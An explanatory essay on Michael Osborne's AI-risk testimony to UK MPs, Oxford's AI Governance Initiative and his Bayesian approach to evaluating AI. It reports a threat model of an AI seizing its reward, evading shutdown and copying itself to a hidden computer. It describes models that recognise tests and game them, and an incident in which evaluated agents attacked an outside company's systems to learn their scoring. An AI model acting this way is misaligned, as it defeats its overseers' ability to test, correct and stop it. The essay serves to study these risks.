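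Cohen explained the danger with animals. A dog trained with treats learns to do what earns them, unless it finds the treat cupboard, while a bear would probably take the bag by force. Osborne also told a dog story, to explain why unbiased data would not by itself make an AI system behave as its designers wish. In Paris in 1908, she said, a dog received steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and then began pushing children in so that it could rescue them. That dog exploited the terms on which people gave the reward, whereas Cohen's bear removes people from the process.

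Cohen thought regulation could prevent the disaster. He called AI "the wrong concept" for a law, because nobody agrees on what it covers and most of it does not carry this risk. Programs that only make predictions, or that imitate people, could remain legal and produce great economic value. He said the law should target long-term planning agents, which use a learned model of the world to choose actions for their effects far in the future. He and Hutter had suggested a similar ban three months earlier.

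When the chair asked for her view, Osborne agreed with everything Cohen had said. She later called the bleak scenario "realistic", arguing that AI is an attempt to capture the quality that let humans change the face of the earth, and that humans had driven the dodo to extinction. She saw every reason to expect that AI might match or far exceed human abilities this century, but did not think this was imminent. She worried most about an arms race, both between the United States and China and among technology companies. She noted that Google had said it would accept more risk in releasing AI because of competition from OpenAI. Because countries had controlled nuclear weapons for decades, she had some hope that they could also agree on rules for advanced AI if they came to see it as comparably dangerous.

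Osborne's advice on regulation differed from Cohen's, though neither of them remarked on it. She wanted governments to judge AI case by case, according to its use. She separated normative questions, about which uses society should allow, from technical ones, such as whether a system can explain itself or withstand attack. She gave police facial recognition as an example of a use to outlaw, but when an MP pressed her, she said only that a ban was worth considering. Cohen's proposal applies to a type of algorithm, whatever its use. A country could adopt both approaches, but rules based on use would do little about the danger he described, since a long-term planning agent could start out in a use that the rules allow.

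Not all the MPs were persuaded. Aaron Bell noted that the witnesses' written evidence used the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk", and compared their concern to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might accidentally end the universe. Cohen answered that academics had looked closely at the fears about CERN and found nothing to worry about, whereas looking closely at AI had strengthened the concern. He admitted it was hard to accept that machines could outwit people in world politics as they do in simple games. Osborne had given the committee a reason to doubt this. She said success at games is a poor guide to the real world because games have explicit rules and usually hide nothing from the players.

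Stephen Metcalfe asked whether people could just pull the plug. Cohen agreed that they could today, but said that a system much cleverer than people would avoid alarming them while they could still do so, and might copy itself to a computer that nobody knew about. Metcalfe thought this unrealistic, then asked whether repeatable behaviour could show that a system was under control. Cohen said that testing a system would not help much in predicting a real catastrophe.

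### What the committee did with the warning

The House of Commons committee, by then renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, in August 2023. The report set out twelve challenges for government. The last was existential risk, a worry the committee attributed to "some people". The committee wrote that if the threat was a possibility, governance should provide protections for national security. It also warned readers not to regard AI as something that creates machines capable of improving themselves and making independent decisions. The report's chapter on the technology quoted Osborne on how far the models of the day fell short of human intelligence and how often progress had exceeded expectations.

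Cozier (2023) nevertheless put the last of the twelve challenges in the headline, *UK Committee calls for international cooperation to address existential challenge of AI*.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee gave existential risk one cautious sentence in the summary of its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). It wrote that the risk might not be an immediate concern but that governments should not ignore it, even if policy should mainly deal with "the here and now". The summary differed from the January evidence on two points. The committee doubted that a global system for governing AI was realistic or even desirable, while both witnesses had hoped for international rules. It also recommended that governments accept that some models will remain unexplainable and focus on testing their outputs, although Cohen had said tests were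 of little use against the worst outcomes.

The inquiry had begun before the hearing, and it took oral evidence from 33 witnesses and published more than 100 written submissions, so nobody can say with confidence how much Cohen and Osborne influenced it. They may have helped get existential risk onto the list, but they did not win support for Cohen's proposed limit on long-term planning agents, which neither report's summary mentions.

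### The predictions in late 2026

Both witnesses were reluctant to give dates. Cohen thought the danger was at least several years away, with a small chance that it would arrive within five years and some chance that it would take another sixty.

Osborne gave MPs a more specific forecast about work. Drawing on the jobs study, she said she was confident that AI was unlikely to compete with people at leadership, mentoring, negotiation or persuasion for at least five years, that is, until at least January 2028. But within seven months of the hearing, a journal had accepted her paper with Frey on generative AI, in which they concluded that social skills no longer protected work that people do through a screen. Much negotiation and persuasion happens by email and video call, so she had already given up a large part of her forecast.

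Cohen's remark about tests has held up better, though he put it too broadly. Højmark and colleagues give hand-picked examples of models that recognise a test of reward-seeking and respond accordingly. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that answer. A simple test would have produced a reassuring result for the wrong reason. But the two sets of invented documents were also a test, designed to be harder for a model to notice, and they exposed the broken promises. Tests can therefore reveal a good deal about how a model behaves now, but they have not shown what a much more capable system would do once it could no longer be stopped, which was the case Cohen had in mind.

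In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked an outside company's systems, apparently to learn how a program was scoring them. This is according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, which describes the August findings of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The incident resembles the early part of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument, in which an agent investigates where its reward comes from even though its designers never meant it to. The resemblance is limited, because a score in an evaluation need not be the reward that shaped a system in training, and an agent may study the scoring only to pass the evaluation. The motive METR described does not extend to the later part of the argument, in which an agent secures its reward permanently and competes with people for energy.

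## The AI Governance Initiative and the case for better measurement, 2023 to 2026

The Oxford Martin School launched AIGI in 2023, the year Osborne gave evidence to MPs. The school says two other programmes started with it, one on net zero and one on the metals needed for the energy transition. The earliest paper in *International AI Governance*, AIGI's list of its work on the subject, dates from July 2023 and deals with international institutions for advanced AI.

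AIGI aims to foresee and reduce lasting risks from AI, and describes itself as one of the few centres to work on this from both the technical and the policy side. Of its two directors, Robert Trager is a social scientist who specialises in international relations and the regulation of the most advanced models, and Osborne is the machine learning specialist. In 2025, two postdoctoral researchers with backgrounds in quantum information and the mathematics of random networks joined a staff that already included a legal researcher.

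In *Governing AI for the public good* (2026), the school credits AIGI with informing policy discussions at the UN and in the EU, Britain and the United States, and says that AIGI affiliates hold senior roles at the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Safety Institute. The school is describing its own influence, and the affiliates' roles do not show that any research changed a rule. AIGI's *Autumn Newsletter* (2025) gives a more concrete example. Marta Ziosi, who leads AIGI's work on best practices, helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most other major providers have signed.

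AIGI's papers range from diplomacy to the inner workings of language models. Ben Harack, a doctoral affiliate, led a 2025 report on how states that sign an agreement on AI could verify that the others were keeping to it. Fazl Barez, AIGI's technical director, published *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, which argues that the reasoning a model writes out before its answer can mislead people about how it reached that answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) has 29 authors, with Trager listed last and Osborne not among them. Her name does not appear in the newsletter either, so AIGI's positions on treaties or risk management are not necessarily hers.

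The same caution applies to two papers on subjects close to her earlier work on employment. Matthew Sharp, a research affiliate, led *Agentic Inequality*, on the gaps in power and opportunity that could develop between people with better AI agents and people with worse ones. The school lists *Token Taxes*, on the economic risks of artificial general intelligence, without naming its authors. Neither listing connects the paper with Osborne or with the 47% study.

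### From corporate power to measurement

In 2023 Osborne's public remarks were mostly about companies. Soon after the hearing she told Computer Weekly, in *AI interview*, that the private sector had been "a bit too powerful" in AI. Companies had the data, the computing power and the engineers, and over ten years they had hired away many of the universities' researchers. She wanted governments to give public institutions better access to computing power, use data trusts for information about the public, and restrict what companies could patent.

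She also explained existential risk by comparing AI systems with companies. She argued that a corporation processes more information than any one person can and pursues a narrow goal, usually shareholder value, at the expense of others. Her example was Volkswagen, which American authorities caught in 2015 using software to get its diesel cars through emissions tests. If people organised as a company could do that, she asked, how much more harm might an AI system of equal or greater ability do? She imagined a system that helps a laboratory make viruses more transmissible, works out that only a release into a real population would test them properly, and persuades a worker to leak one.

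The virus story involves a different mechanism from the argument Osborne had published with Cohen and Hutter. In the story, the system takes the task people gave it too literally but never takes control of its reward, so Turner's doubts about whether trained systems aim at reward hardly apply. The story does require a system that can manipulate a trained professional, and in the same interview Osborne called the AI of the day "very far" from human-level intelligence.

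At the end of the interview, she defended the Luddites as people protesting a real threat to their livelihoods. She said that industrialisation brought English workers no wage gains for about 60 years, and that politics shapes which technologies people get. Speaking to Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, she warned against having "a human dummy rubber-stamping decisions made by an AI".

In her statement for the Future of Life Institute, Osborne writes that her greatest concern is that people's capacity to measure AI systems is falling behind their capacity to build them. Capable observers disagree about what today's models can do and how to govern them, and the evidence is too thin and too poorly calibrated to resolve the disagreement.

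In September 2026 she took this into a public debate about whether AI was slipping out of human control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had issued a warning. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, took the warning seriously but did not want it used as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with China. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, argued that nobody could tell whether AI was getting out of control with the instruments available. They presented better instruments as a realistic way to rein in both AI and the companies that own it.

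If they are right, people who say AI is under control have no better evidence than people who say it is not. Governments still have to decide what to do before better measurements exist. Some of the rules Osborne has favoured can go ahead without them. A ban on police facial recognition, which she had told MPs was worth considering, depends mainly on what a society is willing to allow, but a rule that takes effect once a model reaches some dangerous ability is useless until somebody can measure that ability.

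### The Bayesian Governance Lab

Osborne founded the Bayesian Governance Lab at Oxford to study how much anyone can know about an AI system and how to make good decisions despite the remaining uncertainty. She objects to decisions based on "point estimates from static benchmarks", meaning single scores from fixed sets of questions. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly scores 80%, but chance in the choice of questions alone makes that score uncertain by about 8 points either way. The score also doesn't indicate how long it will hold. She would replace it with an estimate that evaluators revise as evidence arrives, using the methods she developed for sensors and optimisation.

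Osborne thinks the most important open question in AI governance may be whether AI will start to speed up its own development, and by how much. She wants to know whether people could detect this, how soon, and with what confidence. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator puts the chance that AI has begun to speed up a laboratory's research at 5%. Each month brings new evidence that is three times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it is not. The evaluator's probability rises to 14% after one month, then 32%, 59% and 81%. If the laboratory has promised to stop and review its work once the probability passes 50%, it stops in the third month. A threshold of 80% would reduce the risk of a false alarm but delay the review by another month, in which the systems may have improved further.

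It is hard to establish that the evidence is three times as probable, since a laboratory might publish more because it bought more chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the quantity an evaluator would ideally measure, a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use. This number compares the extra research productivity that an improvement in AI generates with the growing difficulty of further progress. If it stays at 0.8, an improvement of one unit leads to further gains of 0.8, 0.64 and so on, for a total of five units including the first. If it stays above 1, each gain is larger than the one before.

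Near the threshold, the two cases are hard to tell apart. At 0.95, the gain in the fifth round after the original improvement is 0.77 units, and at 1.05 it is 1.28. An evaluator whose measurements could be off by a third in either direction might confuse them. The paper also points out that current evaluations measure parts of the feedback loop but not how much a better AI researcher speeds up later development. Changepoint detection can find a break in a series of measurements, but it cannot measure that effect.

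Nobody can test everything a model might do, so Osborne treats evaluation as a problem of experimental design, in which the evaluator chooses what to measure next based on current beliefs and cost. If an evaluator is 98% sure that a model can do an easy programming task and evenly split on a harder one, the expected information from a yes-or-no result is 0.14 bits for the easy task and 1 bit for the hard one. Even if the hard task costs five times as much to run, it still gives more information for the same money, 0.2 bits compared with 0.14. But this calculation leaves out how much each result matters. A 2% chance that a model can help someone make a weapon deserves more attention than a 50% chance that it can write a decent sonnet, so the evaluator also has to put a value on the consequences.

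Osborne's statement describes a programme but reports no results from it. Similar work is under way elsewhere. *BayesAME* (2026), short for Bayesian Active Model Evaluation, draws on several recent methods for testing language models with fewer questions, and on *Bayesian quadrature for ratios*, a paper Osborne co-wrote.

She wants this work to produce safety claims that are calibrated, open to audit, and explicit about their assumptions and when they expire, since every claim loses value as developers update the system. Many developers now make if-then commitments, such as a promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain ability. She points out that such a promise is only as sound as the monitoring used to decide whether the condition has been met. She also wants human overseers to be able to question and safely overrule the monitoring's outputs, so that they are not the rubber stamps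 she had warned about.

### What a hundred clean tests can establish

A simple illustration, which is not from Osborne's work, shows what such a claim would contain. An evaluator runs 100 independent tests on a system and sees no failures. Before the tests, the evaluator considered every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Afterwards:

probability that the failure rate is below x = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰¹

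Setting this to 95% gives an x of about 2.9%, so the evaluator can be 95% sure that the system fails less than 2.9% of the time. A system used a million times a day could still fail about 29,000 times a day within that bound. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

The bound also depends on the tests being independent. If the 100 tests are ten questions, each reworded ten times, and the system treats every rewording alike, the evaluator has only ten independent results, and the bound rises to about 24%.

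The larger difficulty is that the bound applies only to behaviour under test. A system that recognised every test and behaved well only then would also produce 100 passes, but it could fail a tenth of the time in real use. It could still fail that often after passing 100,000 such tests, for which the formula would give a bound of 0.003%. Like the camera readings in Cohen and Osborne's argument about reward, the passes are consistent with both a safe system and one that is safe only when tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that collecting more data under the same testing conditions does not by itself solve the problem.

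A perfect record can even be grounds for suspicion. Under the uniform prior, an ordinary system had only a 1 in 101 chance of passing all 100 tests, while a system that always detects a test was certain to pass. An evaluator who initially gave the second kind a probability of 1% should now give it about 50%. The uniform prior causes most of that jump, because it implies an expected failure rate of one half. If the evaluator had good reason to think an ordinary system had an even chance of passing every test, the probability would rise only from 1% to about 2%. The same 100 results therefore support very different conclusions depending on an assumption that the score alone doesn't reveal, which is a strong argument for stating assumptions, as Osborne insists.

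She asks whether, and under what conditions, evaluators can even in principle infer a system's behaviour in use from test data. They can if the tests are enough like real use, which they can partly check. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved in standard alignment tests and in simulations of real use. The model showed signs of recognising an evaluation roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in the standard tests as in real traffic, while the rates in the simulations were within 2.6 times those in real traffic.

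This is a large improvement, but the detection was done by separate calls to GPT-5.2, and a model may miss signs that it would also fail to show. Recognising a test also does not prove that a model behaves differently in it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reviews three publicly documented cases, which differ in their evidence on this point. In one, a model recognised the BrowseComp benchmark and exploited it. In another, researchers found internal signs that a model had recognised a test, but they had no matching measurement of its behaviour. To apply the 2.9% figure to real use, an evaluator needs to measure both recognition and behaviour, and to do so again after each update.

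### Measurement inside the industry

Osborne had used the Volkswagen scandal to show how ruthless a company can be. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), an essay by Gasser and colleagues in *Issues in Science and Technology*, uses it to show what happens to a test once the people being tested know how it works. Gasser and colleagues argue that AI evaluations belong to the industry they are supposed to assess and are subject to the same competitive pressures. Once a score matters, developers optimize for it. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had ended up in GPT-4's training data, which made it hard to tell how much of a high score reflected ability and how much reflected familiarity with the test. A harder benchmark, they argue, only delays the problem.

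They overstate how quickly this happens. They write that models learn from an evaluation while it is still running, but running a test does not normally change a model. A developer has to train the model on the test, or on something like it, and can decide not to. A model can still change its behaviour when it recognises a test, and that is enough for their argument to apply to Osborne's, because her methods could then produce a precise, calibrated estimate of how well the model has learned to pass.

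Gasser and colleagues propose a remedy that partly resembles Osborne's. They want every major evaluation framework to have a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless somebody revalidates it. Their reason is that developers and models adapt to tests, while Osborne wants claims to expire because the system changes. Regulators would need both kinds of expiry, since a test whose questions have leaked can mislead them even about a newly released model.

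Changepoint detection could help show when a test is becoming less useful. Gasser and colleagues list three signs: scores that suddenly reach the maximum, shrinking differences between the best systems, and gains on the test without matching gains in real-world performance. Statisticians can watch for all three and attach a probability to each alarm. To detect the third, they need records of how systems perform after release, most of which the companies hold. The essay cites a March 2026 report in which NIST, America's standards institute, found such post-release monitoring underdeveloped.

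Outside evaluators also have to keep their questions from leaking to developers, while developers want to protect their models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current and proposed arrangements do not guarantee either side enough privacy, and that evaluators' privacy has received particularly little attention. Fixing this requires secure ways of running tests, and probably laws that oblige companies to allow them, rather than better statistics.

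Osborne has less of an answer to another point Gasser and colleagues make, that technical experts alone cannot decide what to measure or whose interests the measurements should serve. Gasser and colleagues would bring in social scientists and the people affected, and use several evaluators with different incentives. AIGI has social scientists and lawyers, but it also has ties to the industry. AIGI and MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, held a summit on testing AI agents where Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were represented, and Osborne is a director of a company that sells AI. Researchers can hardly study these systems without dealing with the firms that build them, but these ties mean that AIGI could be only one of the several evaluators the essay calls for.

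In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, start from AI companies' warnings about their own products. They argue that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should demand more from these companies than promises of economic growth. Osborne could agree with most of this. In 2023 she asked for public computing power and limits on patents for much the same reason, and a demand for calibrated evidence would apply to a company's warnings as well as its reassurances.

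But she also calls the existential threat real, and considers self-improving AI perhaps the most consequential question in governance. Measuring self-improvement better would not show what the public is owed in return for its money and data, and would do little about the wrongful arrests and refused welfare benefits that she blamed on AI in 2023. Her statement does include present-day uses, from healthcare to defence, among the reasons for making AI safer. The same statistical methods would work on an algorithm that decides benefit claims, but the agencies that run such algorithms would first have to hand over their records.
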